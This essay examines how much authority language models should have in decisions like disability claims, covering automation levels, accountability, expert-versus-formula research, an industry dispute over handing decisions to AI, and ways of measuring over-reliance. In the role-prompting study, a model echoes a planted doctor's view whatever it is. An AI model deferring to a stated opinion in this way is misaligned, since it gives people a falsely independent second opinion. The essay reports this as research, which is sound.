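# How much authority language models should have in decisions: over-reliance, expanding roles and human oversight

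## What is the difference between supporting a decision and making one?

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then train it further to follow instructions, so that people can make requests and get answers in ordinary language. The same model can find a passage in a long file, shorten a report, compare two options or draft a letter. If developers connect it to other software, it can also send the letter or release a payment.

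Doctors, caseworkers, judges, soldiers and private individuals now use language models when making decisions. Much of this use is decision support, meaning help for the person who has to decide. The term is older than language models. Hospitals and airlines have long used computer aids that warn, diagnose or advise, but most were built for a single task. A language model can help at almost any stage of the work, and moving it from one stage to another may require only a differently worded request. This raises the question of how much authority these models should have, and whether people should use them only as tools or may hand some decisions over to them entirely.

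### One claim, six roles

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an official must decide whether a claimant meets the regulations' conditions for a disability benefit. The claimant's file is about 140 pages long and contains the claim form, letters from two doctors, an employer's statement, a record of earlier payments and a report of a home visit.

The smallest role for a model is retrieving documents. The official asks for the rules on conditions that come and go, and for anything from the hospital, and the model finds the pages. A model can also guide the official through them. It marks the paragraph where the consultant describes how far the claimant can walk, points to a date in the employer's statement that conflicts with the form, and leaves the reading to the official. A model that summarises has a larger role, because the official may now read one page instead of 140, and the model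 has chosen what goes on that page. The British Home Office has piloted summaries of this kind for asylum interviews. A model that recommends adds a conclusion, such as that the claim fails on the walking test, usually with reasons. If the model decides, its conclusion is the outcome of the claim unless somebody steps in. If it carries out the decision, it changes things outside the file by stopping the payment, sending the refusal and perhaps demanding back money already paid.

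The one who makes a decision need not be the one who carries it out. A clerk may enter a result that the model reached, or the model may execute what an official decided. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of catastrophic risks from AI, treats recommending an action and executing it as different responsibilities, because permission to act directly can change how fast and how reversible the consequences are, and it removes a chance to review them first. An office that brings in a model therefore has to decide permissions separately for each action. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which deals with research teams, lists proposing, recommending, executing, approving, stopping and escalating as separate permissions, and an actor may hold one without the others.

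### Stages and levels of automation

Engineers faced the same problem earlier, in cockpits and control rooms. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) sets out a widely used scheme, intended as an objective basis for choosing which functions of a system to automate and how far. It divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and implementing it. Each stage has its own level of automation, on a ten-level scale from fully manual to fully automatic. A designer can automate the gathering of information almost completely and still leave the selection of a decision to a person.

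For the later stages, a paper on aviation by MITRE, an American research organisation, gives a shorter scale with four levels. At the first, decision support, the system makes suggestions and the human decides and acts. At the second, the system decides and acts with the human's agreement. At the third, the human can only veto, and at the fourth, the human does nothing. An official who reads a recommendation and then writes the refusal is at the first level. An official who receives a list of refusals each morning that will go out at five o'clock unless someone objects is at the third, though both might describe the model as an aid.

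The six roles fit into the scheme roughly as follows.

| Role of the model | Stage | Level of automation | What the official still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving documents | Acquiring information | High | Reads, weighs and decides |
| Guiding a reader | Acquiring information, with some analysis | Low to middle | Reads the marked passages, weighs and decides |
| Summarising | Analysing information | High | Reads the summary and decides |
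| Recommending | Selecting a decision | Middle | Accepts or rejects |
| Deciding | Selecting a decision | High | Vetoes, or nothing |
| Carrying out | Implementing the decision | High | Stops or reverses, if the system allows it |

Summarising comes before recommending in the list, but it can automate its own stage more completely than a recommendation automates the next one. An official can reject a recommendation based on what is in the file, but an official who has only the summary cannot check it against the file.

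Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers often automate a person's decision process while intending to support it. In the usual design, the system does its own analysis and shows a recommendation with an explanation, so the person reasons backwards from an answer. Two other designs leave more of the analysis to the person. One presents evidence for and against several hypotheses without recommending any of them. The other, a "reflection machine", only asks questions about the person's own reasoning. Holmberg and colleagues did not test their argument with an experiment, and they accept high automation where stakes are low or time is short.

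The stages and levels describe how a tool is designed better than they predict how people will use it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with a fellow researcher that models built on human information processing may not describe what operators do in complex systems. An office that knows its tool sits at "selecting a decision, middle level" knows what the official is supposed to do, but not whether the official will do it.

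### The roles that researchers give to models

Six roles are a simplification. *Who Does What?* (Chappidi, Singh and Krauze, 2026) reviewed 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which a language model helped with decisions and a person stayed involved, and sorted the designs into 17 recurring roles. Medicine was the most common field, with 29 papers. Some of the roles closely match the benefits example. The "knowledge checker" looks up facts, in some designs from a supplied collection of documents, and the "criteria applicator" applies written rules to a case, as a model does when it recommends a decision on a claim. Other roles have no obvious place on a scale from retrieving information to carrying out a decision. For example, a model may give a second opinion, argue against a decision a person has already registered, or combine a group's views into a consensus.

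Chappidi and colleagues also placed the roles on a spectrum from human to machine control. The "judge", which scores or evaluates, and the "role taker", which is told to act as, for example, an expert doctor and asked for the answer, are near the machine end. The "data processor", which organizes raw material, and the "implicit reasoner", which helps a person think but is explicitly told not to supply a decision, are near the human end. Their catalogue lists 19 papers in which the model made a prediction and explained it, and two that used the implicit reasoner. Even in research that keeps a person in the loop, then, designs that give the person an answer far outnumber those that withhold one. These are published studies and may not reflect what offices and hospitals buy. Of the 113 papers, 48 combined at least two roles. One of the most common pairs joined the data processor to a model that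 predicts, so a system that looks like clerical help at one step can produce the answer at the next.

The role a model is given can also change its answers. Chappidi and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an older model, 100 radiology reports, half of them from patients with a blood clot in the lung, and asked for a diagnosis under differently worded roles. Accuracy ranged from 87 to 95 per cent depending on the role. In the second-opinion role, the prompt included a doctor's view that the researchers had made up. GPT-4o missed ten of the 50 clots when the doctor had found no clot, and five when the doctor had found one. In six reports, it agreed with the doctor whichever view the prompt contained. Newer models will have different error rates, and no human took part in this test. But people who state their own view before asking a model for a second opinion may get an answer that is less independent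 than it seems.

### Formal and effective authority

In the benefits office, the law gives the official formal authority, which is the recognised right to make a decision, with the duty to answer for it. Effective authority is actual influence over what is decided, whoever holds the formal right. The distinction comes from the economics of organisations. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls the second kind "real authority" and examines when a subordinate would have it.

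In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out what a set of possible projects is worth. The superior succeeds with probability E and the subordinate with probability e. A superior who has found out picks the best project. One who has not approves whatever the subordinate proposes, since any other choice would be a guess and might well be worse. The superior's expected payoff is

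EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where B is the value of the best project to the superior, α is the share of that value the superior can expect from the subordinate's favourite, and g(E) is the cost of finding out. The middle term is the interesting one. With probability (1 − E)e the subordinate's choice goes through, and the subordinate has real authority with no formal authority at all.

Suppose an official has time to study one file in five, and a model produces a usable proposal for 95 claims in 100. The model's proposal then settles 0.8 × 0.95, or 76 per cent, of the claims, even though the official signs every one. The official need not be lazy to do this, because approval is the sensible choice given what they know. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. The analogy is limited because their subordinate is a person with interests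 and a career. For a language model, α is better read as how well its proposals fit what the law requires and the agency wants, and an office may have little idea how good that fit is.

A model can shape a decision without recommending anything. Suppose a benefits office has 2,000 existing awards to review but only enough staff to review 100, and a model ranks the awards by the likelihood of an error. Officials study the top 100 carefully and decide each on its merits. They keep their formal authority, but the ranking has determined which 100 people must produce bank statements and doctors' letters. It has also left 1,900 awards unexamined, including any that pay the claimant too little. As *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* also notes, an actor that controls which evidence or alternatives people see can shape a decision without any right of final approval. The earlier choice of what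 to measure also influences the decision. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how need turns into a predicted cost, risk into a probability and opportunity into an eligibility threshold, all before anyone makes a final decision.

The list's authority depends on the office as well as the software. The ranking is a suggestion if officials may work through the awards in any order, but it is close to an instruction if a manager asks them to justify every departure from it, whatever they think of its quality. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) argues that staff in organisations generally may have to follow a system they distrust, and may trust a system's advice without accepting its right to direct them.

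Some of the effective authority over a decision may belong to the company that sold the language model, rather than to the official or the office. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, points out that the vendor has already trained the model towards certain values, and that the buyer can reword requests but cannot undo that training. Park tested commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and versions of Meta's Llama from before and after this training, on 20 two-option management scenarios. The trained Llama was much less able than the earlier version to change its recommendation when the circumstances gave a legitimate reason to, and the commercial models were at least roughly as rigid. An agency that adopts such a model may also adopt the vendor's priorities.

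### Reliance, delegation and oversight

An official over-relies on the model by accepting a wrong recommendation to refuse the claim, and under-relies on it by rejecting a correct one. Appropriate reliance means telling right from wrong output and acting on the difference, which is harder than trusting the model more or trusting it less. All three terms describe what people do with particular outputs, and researchers have formulas for measuring them. Automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgement, can lead to over-reliance. It produces errors of commission, such as following a bad recommendation, and errors of omission, such as overlooking a hospital letter because the summary left it out. A model can prevent some of these errors by abstaining, that is, by declining to recommend when its confidence is too low. Joint performance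 is how well the official and the model do together, which can be compared with how well each does alone.

A model may come to decide claims through delegation or role creep. In delegation, the agency explicitly lets the model make some decisions within stated limits. It might let the model approve renewals below a certain sum where nothing has changed, but leave every refusal to an official. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes setting the model's authority by risk, with full autonomy for routine tasks, mandatory supervision for medium-risk ones, and only a supporting role in operations such as robotic surgery. In role creep, the model's role grows without anyone deciding that it should. For example, the agency buys a search tool, an update adds summaries, officials with a backlog begin asking the model whether to refuse claims, and a year later the refusal letters repeat the model's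 wording.

Human oversight, the usual safeguard in both cases, consists of arrangements that let a person understand, check, overrule or stop a system. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a reviewer needs adequate information, competence, time and a practical ability to refuse, and a signature does not guarantee that the reviewer had them.

Automation erodes the competence that people need to oversee it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it fails, when the process is already behaving oddly and controlling it takes more skill than usual. Yet skills fade without use, and even a highly motivated person cannot keep watch for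 rare events for more than about half an hour. Bainbridge called checking the machine's decisions "an impossible task" if the computer has the job because human judgement was not good enough, and asked by what standard the human should then accept or reject them.

A benefits official has more time to act than the operator of a boiling reactor, but the argument about practice carries over better. If the model handles the plain claims, the official gets the contradictory ones without the daily practice that taught officials what a sound file looks like. Deskilling is the loss of unaided ability through work with an automated aid. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

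## Why withhold the final decision from a language model, and what speaks against it?

Bainbridge's argument suggests that officials may lose the skill to check a model's work. If they do, an agency could reasonably ask why they should keep the final decision. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this long before language models existed. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, separated the ability to make a decision from the power to make it. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election. Similarly, a model might assess disability claims very well and still have no right to settle them. Some people would restrict models because they doubt the models' ability, while others would deny them the power, or formal authority, to decide however able they are.

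### Who answers for a wrong refusal?

According to the argument from accountability, a person must make the final decision on something as serious as a disability claim, because whoever decides must be someone who can be punished, fired or sued if the decision is wrong. A language model can't be, since it owns nothing and has no career to lose. Moor writes, "One cannot sue a computer." In his view, a computer can cause an outcome without being legally or morally responsible for it.

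That conclusion goes further than the premises. They require somebody to answer for the refusal, but that could be the agency that chose the model or the company that sold it. Moor himself gives the responsibility to the people who delegate, and says they must keep asking how competent the computer is, what shows that competence, and why it serves human values better than a person would. He feared that economic pressure would stop them from asking.

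A more damaging objection is that the person who makes the final decision may be blamed for an outcome they did not control. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technical system rather than the person.

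One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a valve jammed open and the reactor lost cooling water. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level. Operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, so they shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, although managers had ignored a recurring fault in the filters and the control room's design had misled the operators. In 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software had misclassified her and that automatic braking was off while the car drove itself. They also cited the safety driver, who had been looking down. Before their report came out, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible.

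A benefits official could easily end up in the same position. The official in the earlier example had time to study one file in five but signed every letter. A signature gives a court someone to question, and the fear of discipline may make the official read more carefully, but the official still won't have time to study every file. The signature may also give the agency and the vendor less reason to fix the model, because a wrong refusal will look like the official's mistake.

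Elish chose a few famous accidents to illustrate a pattern, so they cannot show how common it is. She also gives a counterexample. In the 1980s, a software error in the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, led to massive overdoses, and the manufacturer, not the technicians, took the blame. People can also blame the machine for a human decision. In Moor's example, a company announces that a computer has decided to lay off a fifth of the staff, when the computer only listed the employees with the least seniority. The argument from accountability therefore supports a human decider who has the time, information and standing to refuse. If the official has none of these, it seems better to hold the agency or vendor directly accountable.

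### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was disturbed that users believed it was intelligent. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that some tasks should stay with people however well computers perform them. Just Tech's short summary of the book, also titled *Computer Power and Human Reason*, explains that he distinguished deciding, a calculation that can be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgement and can include non-numerical factors such as emotion.

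Weizenbaum argues that judges and psychiatrists make choices that call for an understanding of human concerns, and that a computer's intelligence, whatever its level, is alien to those concerns. Even a computer's correct decisions would therefore rest on grounds that no human being should accept, so it should not be given such tasks. He adds, in a passage that Berry (2024) quotes at length in *Judging Computation*, that "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom", since nobody has a way of making computers wise. As the word "now" suggests, this second objection could lapse if computers improved, but he means the first to hold "always and necessarily".

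Moor replied that Weizenbaum had confused being an outsider with being incompetent. A doctor from another culture may treat patients better than anyone in the community can, and a computer that never has an infection may still be good at choosing antibiotics. Moor's example was MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on bacterial infections. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75 per cent of cases.

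Moor also distinguished clear standards from fuzzy ones. A long record is enough to establish competence when every decision turns out right or wrong, as in betting on horses, but the decider's reasons matter more when people disagree about what counts as right, as in grading essays. He saw nothing in principle to prevent a computer from giving excellent reasons for a judicial decision. Judging competence by the reasons given is harder with language models, though, because they can write a persuasive justification for almost any conclusion. MYCIN's explanations drew on the rules it had used to reach its advice.

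The psychologist Paul Meehl and his successors challenged a different assumption, that expert judgement is good enough to be the safe choice. In an early study from 1928, the sociologist Burgess counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and earlier offences, were favourable in the records of each of 3,000 parolees. Three prison psychiatrists who judged the same parolees' prospects were slightly better than the count at predicting success on parole but much worse at predicting failure, and they left many cases undecided.

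*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reported on 136 studies comparing formulas with expert judgement in predicting health and human behaviour. It counted a study as favouring one side only if the difference in accuracy was at least roughly that between 50 and 60 per cent correct. Of the 136 studies, 64 favoured the formula, 64 were about equal and 8 favoured the expert. In most of them, the experts had all of the formula's information and more. Training and experience made little difference. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues), put the average advantage of mechanical prediction at about 10 per cent. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes) drew the same conclusion from research on numerical predictions,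 such as graduate students' grades.

This evidence is strong, but it covers only predictions that could be checked against an outcome. Researchers can find out whether a prisoner broke parole, but no later event shows whether the prisoner deserved parole, and Weizenbaum was concerned with choices of that second kind. The studies also tested formulas rather than language models. A formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs, while a language model's accuracy can shift with the wording of its role, as Chappidi and colleagues found.

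Some of the formulas also needed people to supply the observations. One scale for predicting the results of electroshock therapy combined 30 ratings of each patient, some of them quite impressionistic, using fixed weights. It correctly predicted 90 per cent of the remissions, against 52 per cent for the psychiatric staff. People made the observations and the formula produced the prediction, which is nearly the reverse of a benefits office where software prepares the file and an official assesses it. An agency that took Meehl seriously might prefer a tested formula to a language model for making the prediction. Whether people and models do better together is a separate question that needs experiments to answer.

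### Unreliable answers

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *To protect science we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators*, argue that where truth matters, users should supply vetted facts and have the model change only their form, which they call zero-shot translation. They point out that training does not require a model's answers to be true. The first stage rewards likely continuations of a text, and a later stage rewards answers that human raters find useful. Models state errors in the same confident tone as correct answers, and small inaccuracies can convince experts as well as lay readers.

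They illustrated the point with two requests to ChatGPT 3.5 in October 2023. The first asked for a summary of the GDPR, the European data protection law, and the output wrongly included explicit consent as a requirement for processing personal data. The second asked for the same summary but supplied a list of facts adapted from the British regulator's guidance, and the output correctly included consent as one of several legal grounds. Similarly, the benefits official would paste in the regulation on walking ability and ask for it in plain English, but would never ask the model what the regulation is.

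Chirag Shah and Emily Bender made a related argument about search engines in *Situating Search* (2022). People looking for information often need to compare sources and see who wrote them, and they learn about their question as they do so. A single ready-made answer, even a correct one, removes much of the opportunity to compare and learn.

The obvious objection to withholding decisions from language models because they are unreliable is that officials make mistakes too. If an official wrongly refuses eight claims in 100 and a model wrongly refuses five, unreliability is a reason to restrict the official. Justifying the restriction on the model requires comparing its errors with the official's on the task in question, which a general description of how language models work cannot do.

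Progress since 2023 has also weakened some of its premises. Mittelstadt and colleagues described a model's answers as merely reflecting a consensus among public sources. That is hard to maintain now that models have found things no public source contained. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes AI systems finding critical security flaws in the internet's core infrastructure. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic and the company's model, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers from 1859. The advice that users must supply every fact themselves is also dated, because models can now search for documents and cite them. An error as elementary as the one about consent is much less likely today.

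Other premises have held up better. A computer can check each step of a formal proof, but no comparable check exists for a disability claim in which two doctors disagree about how far the claimant can walk. Moor's demand that competence be shown separately for each kind of decision still applies, and skill in mathematics is weak evidence of skill in judging disability claims. Mittelstadt and colleagues also warned that when a model is reliable on matters that are easy to check, people more readily accept its errors on other matters. That problem may grow as models improve. Their own remedy, using models only to transform supplied text, is also incomplete. They acknowledge that models sometimes add false information even then, for example by inventing functions when they write code for an obscure software library.

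### One error, many decisions

An official who misunderstands the walking test affects only the claims that official handles, but if a single model handles every claim in the country, the same mistake affects all of them. This is the argument from scale against giving any single model the final decision. It also depends on the premise that many linked errors are worse than the same number of scattered ones.

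Some arithmetic makes the difference clearer. Suppose an agency decides *n* claims, each with a probability *p* of error, and the errors on any two claims have a correlation of *ρ*. The expected number of errors is *np*, whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the number tends to stray from that expectation, is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 claims and a 5 per cent error rate, the agency should expect 50 errors. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 7, and nearly every batch of 1,000 will contain between 30 and 70. If the correlation between errors is 0.1, the standard deviation rises to about 69. Many batches would then have few errors and an occasional one would have well over 100, so a test on one batch could make the model look better or worse than it is. The errors would also tend to affect the same sort of claimant, such as people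 whose condition comes and goes. Someone refused for this reason could apply again at another office and be refused again by the same mistake.

The reply is that a repeated error is easier to find and correct. Formulas, for example, are easy to test partly because they are consistent. An agency that discovers the error can rerun every affected claim, whereas retraining several hundred officials is slow and may not work. Officials' errors are also not independent, because officials attend the same courses and follow the same guidance.

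The strength of this reply depends on how soon someone notices the error. Elish notes that the public learned of the Therac-25 accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, and there were six known accidents in all. It is also doubtful that a human decider solves the problem. If officials mostly accept what the model recommends, the same error recurs in decisions signed by many different people. The argument from scale better supports testing a model on old files, or having officials decide a random sample of claims without it, than requiring human approval of each decision.

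### The claim to be heard by a person

A claimant may object to a machine's decision without thinking it inaccurate. They may believe that anyone facing a serious decision should be able to put their case to a person who can understand it and change the result. On this view, giving a model the final word denies claimants something they are due. Some laws give people a right to a human decision, but the moral argument does not depend on them.

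The evidence that a hearing leads to more accurate decisions, which would be one reason to value it, is not encouraging. Grove and Meehl describe a 1943 study in which counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. The counsellors had test scores, school records, personality inventories and an eight-page form, and they interviewed each student. A formula that used only an aptitude score and the high school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counsellors did and men's grades better. Predicting grades is a much narrower task than assessing a disability, and a claimant may mention something in an interview that isn't in the file. Still, we can't assume that a conversation makes a decision more accurate.

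The other possible value of a hearing is in how the agency treats the claimant. A person who explains what a bad day is like, and gets an answer from someone who has listened, has been treated as more than a file, even if the answer is no. This is true even if hearings change few outcomes, provided the official has some freedom to depart from the model's conclusion. An official who can only read that conclusion out offers the claimant very little.

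Language models complicate the matter because they can hold a conversation. A claimant might find it easier to describe a humiliating symptom to a model than to a stranger, and might prefer an answer today to a hearing in five months. Supporters of human hearings can reply that claimants are owed, among other things, understanding from someone who could be in the same position. But if some claimants do not want a hearing, this argument supports a right to ask for one and gives no reason to make a human decide every claim.

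### The dispute of November 2026

The companies that build the models came to quarrel publicly over these arguments. On 25 November 2026, the news site Axios published a report by Mills (2026), *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. According to unnamed sources, a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than any human. Mills reports that supporters make an argument similar to Meehl's. Once AI can demonstrably prevent disasters or cure diseases better than people can, they say, keeping control would be irrational and perhaps unethical. As an example, they say people should drive much less if statistics show that self-driving cars are safer.

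Mills also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in a February interview that "we really want to turn it over" in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". Amodei had also said that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. Executives at other companies had been speaking up for human control without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

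Amodei responded the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest that he wanted humans to surrender their free will. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he said that the Axios article had blurred the difference between AI governing society and AI completing a task from beginning to end. He compared AI governing society to autocracy, which would be wrong even if it made decisions more efficiently. His view of AI completing whole tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software, was mixed, but he thought that more autonomy was clearly desirable in many such cases and would save lives. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that he would accept limits on using AI to build the next AI systems, and a slower pace where people need time to adapt to losing jobs.

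Amodei also accused rivals of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" without changing their products (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed about the slogans. Axios stood by its reporting, and The Straits Times pointed out that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks (*Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*, 2026).

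The two sides are closer than the headlines suggest. Altman has called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and Amodei has used the same words about handing governance to AI. Ball, whose essay gives his own views and not OpenAI's, rejects what he calls a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace people in running society. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. All of these executives work for companies that sell increasingly autonomous systems, and their statements about human control are also marketing.

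Amodei's distinction is useful and fits most of what he had said before. Driving is a task, even though lives depend on it. Public administration is less clear. Deciding one disability claim looks like a task, but a refusal is an act of the state, and a model that decides every claim in the country does much of the work of a government ministry. A society could hand over much of its government by delegating a series of tasks that each seem sensible to delegate.

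Moor made a similar distinction in 1979. He thought that computers should never decide our basic goals and values or the priorities among them, and that for nearly every other decision, the choice between a computer and a person should depend on results. He even allowed that people should perhaps lose the power to override a computer, if computers drove far more safely and accidents rose sharply whenever humans intervened. Amodei's appeal to legitimacy differs from Moor's appeal to results because it would rule out some arrangements that work well.

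### What would survive a perfectly accurate model?

If a model never got a disability claim wrong, the arguments from unreliability and scale would both disappear, since there would be no errors to repeat. Shah and Bender's concern about what people learn by comparing sources would remain. So would Mittelstadt and colleagues' point that whether we can automate something and whether we want to are separate questions, though they are discussing scientific writing and thinking, and it is harder to believe that many people value assessing benefit claims for its own sake.

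Part of the argument from accountability would still hold. Nobody would need compensation for a wrong refusal, but some claimants would suffer under a rule that the model had applied correctly. A minister or legislator should have to answer for that rule, and an official's signature on each letter would not help.

Weizenbaum's objection to decisions made on alien grounds does not depend on accuracy, so it would stand even if a model were always right. His point about wisdom is less secure, because good enough performance might persuade people that computers had become wise. The idea of perfect accuracy also has limits. A model can be right about whether a claimant can walk 50 metres without severe pain, but how far people should have to be able to walk before the state stops supporting them is a choice about values, which a model cannot get right in the same sense.

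Better predictions would weaken the argument for giving claimants a hearing the least. They would remove one reason for a hearing, but claimants would have just as much interest in explaining themselves to a person who can respond. An agency could meet that interest by offering anyone who asks a hearing with an official who can change the result, and still let the model decide the remaining claims.

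## How often do people accept a model's wrong answers?

An official who still makes the final decision can protect claimants from a model's mistakes only by noticing them. Researchers can test how often people notice by planting wrong answers and seeing who accepts them. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers count.

### Measuring reliance

Many of these experiments use the judge-advisor system, a design psychologists first developed to study advice between people. A participant answers a question alone, sees advice and answers again. Researchers then compare the two answers to see what the advice changed.

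When the answers are numbers, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose a benefits official estimates that the agency overpaid a claimant by £2,000. A model's estimate is £3,000, and the official settles on £2,400. The official has moved £400 of the £1,000 between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.4. It would be 0 if the official had ignored the model and 1 if the official had adopted its figure.

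People usually give advice less weight than it deserves. When their own estimate and an adviser's are independent and equally good, it is usually better to move halfway towards the adviser's. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37 per cent when the description was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested the advice would be good.

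The weight of advice measures how far people move towards advice, whether the advice is good or bad, so these results do not show that people resist a model's errors fairly well. Moving from £2,000 towards £3,000 is an improvement if the claimant owes £3,000 and a mistake if the first estimate was right. The measure also does not suit a choice between granting and refusing a claim, because a person cannot move partway from one to the other.

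For choices of that kind, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two ratios. They leave out every case in which the advice matches the person's first answer, because such a case cannot show whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgement. When there are only two possible answers and the person and the model disagree, one of them must be right. The ratios are

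relative AI reliance = cases in which the person was wrong, the model was right and the person switched / all cases in which the person was wrong and the model was right

relative self-reliance = cases in which the person was right, the model was wrong and the person held firm / all cases in which the person was right and the model was wrong

Someone who accepts all of a model's advice scores 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance, and someone who ignores the model scores the reverse. Appropriate reliance requires a high score on both. Other researchers have since adopted these ratios. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), for example, uses them in a study where people judged whether reviews were genuine.

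Suppose an official decides 100 claims alone and then decides them again after seeing a model's recommendations. Alone, the official gets 40 wrong. The model is right on 30 of those, and the official switches to the model's answer on 24, so relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.80. The official gets the other 60 right at first. The model is wrong on 20 of those, and the official keeps the right answer on only 5, so relative self-reliance is 5/20, or 0.25.

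The official now has 69 correct decisions: 40 on which the official and the model were both right from the start, 24 from switching to the model's answer, and 5 from resisting it. That is up from 60, but the model alone is right on 70, so the official would have done slightly better by accepting every recommendation.

The official's final decision matches the model's on 89 of the 100 claims. This agreement rate is easy to collect, but a manager can learn very little from it about whether the official over-relies on the model or whether the model is good. The table compares this official with two colleagues who give the same first answers and see the same recommendations.

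| | Switches to right advice | Resists wrong advice | Agrees with the model | Changes first answer | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official | 24 of 30 | 5 of 20 | 89 | 39 | 69 |
| Second official | 30 of 30 | 11 of 20 | 89 | 39 | 81 |
| Third official | 19 of 30 | 0 of 20 | 89 | 39 | 59 |

All three officials agree with the model equally often and change their minds equally often. The second does much better than the model, while the third would have done better without it.

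Researchers can also disagree about what counts as over-reliance. The model in this example is wrong on 30 claims, and the first official ends up making the same mistake on 25 of them, but had already made it without the model on 10 of those. An auditor looking for wrong decisions that nobody caught would count all 25, although the model made only 15 of them worse.

In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found no agreed way to measure it. Ten used relative AI reliance and nine used relative self-reliance. Others counted every acceptance of a wrong answer, whatever the person had thought first. Many also asked people how much they trusted the system, which does not show what they did with its advice.

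If a model's errors follow no pattern that a person could recognise, no measure can help the person detect them. Schemmer and colleagues point out that the best policy in that case is to follow whichever of the two, person or model, is more accurate on average. Benefits officials are in a better position because they can check a recommendation against the file, if they have time to read it.

### Wrong answers on a reasoning test

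Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments on people who could ask a chatbot for help with a reasoning test. Including a small online replication, the experiments covered 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials, each consisting of one question put to one person. The test was a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

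The chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions. For each question, it randomly gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Participants didn't have to open the chat and could give any answer they liked.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked without the chatbot and got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Another 238 could use it, and they got 71.0 per cent right when it was set to give correct answers and 31.5 per cent when it was set to give wrong ones. They opened the chat on just over half of the questions. When they did, they followed correct advice 92.7 per cent of the time and wrong advice 79.8 per cent of the time.

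The last figure, 79.8 per cent, overstates how often wrong advice misled people. It includes people who would have made the same mistake alone, because Shaw and Nave planted the mistakes that people tend to make on these questions, and participants did not record a first answer that would have identified those people. The figure also leaves out everyone who kept the chat closed.

The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, about 14 percentage points, is a better measure of the harm because participants were randomly assigned to the two groups. Using the chatbot was optional. If it had no effect on people who left it closed, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points among those who opened it.

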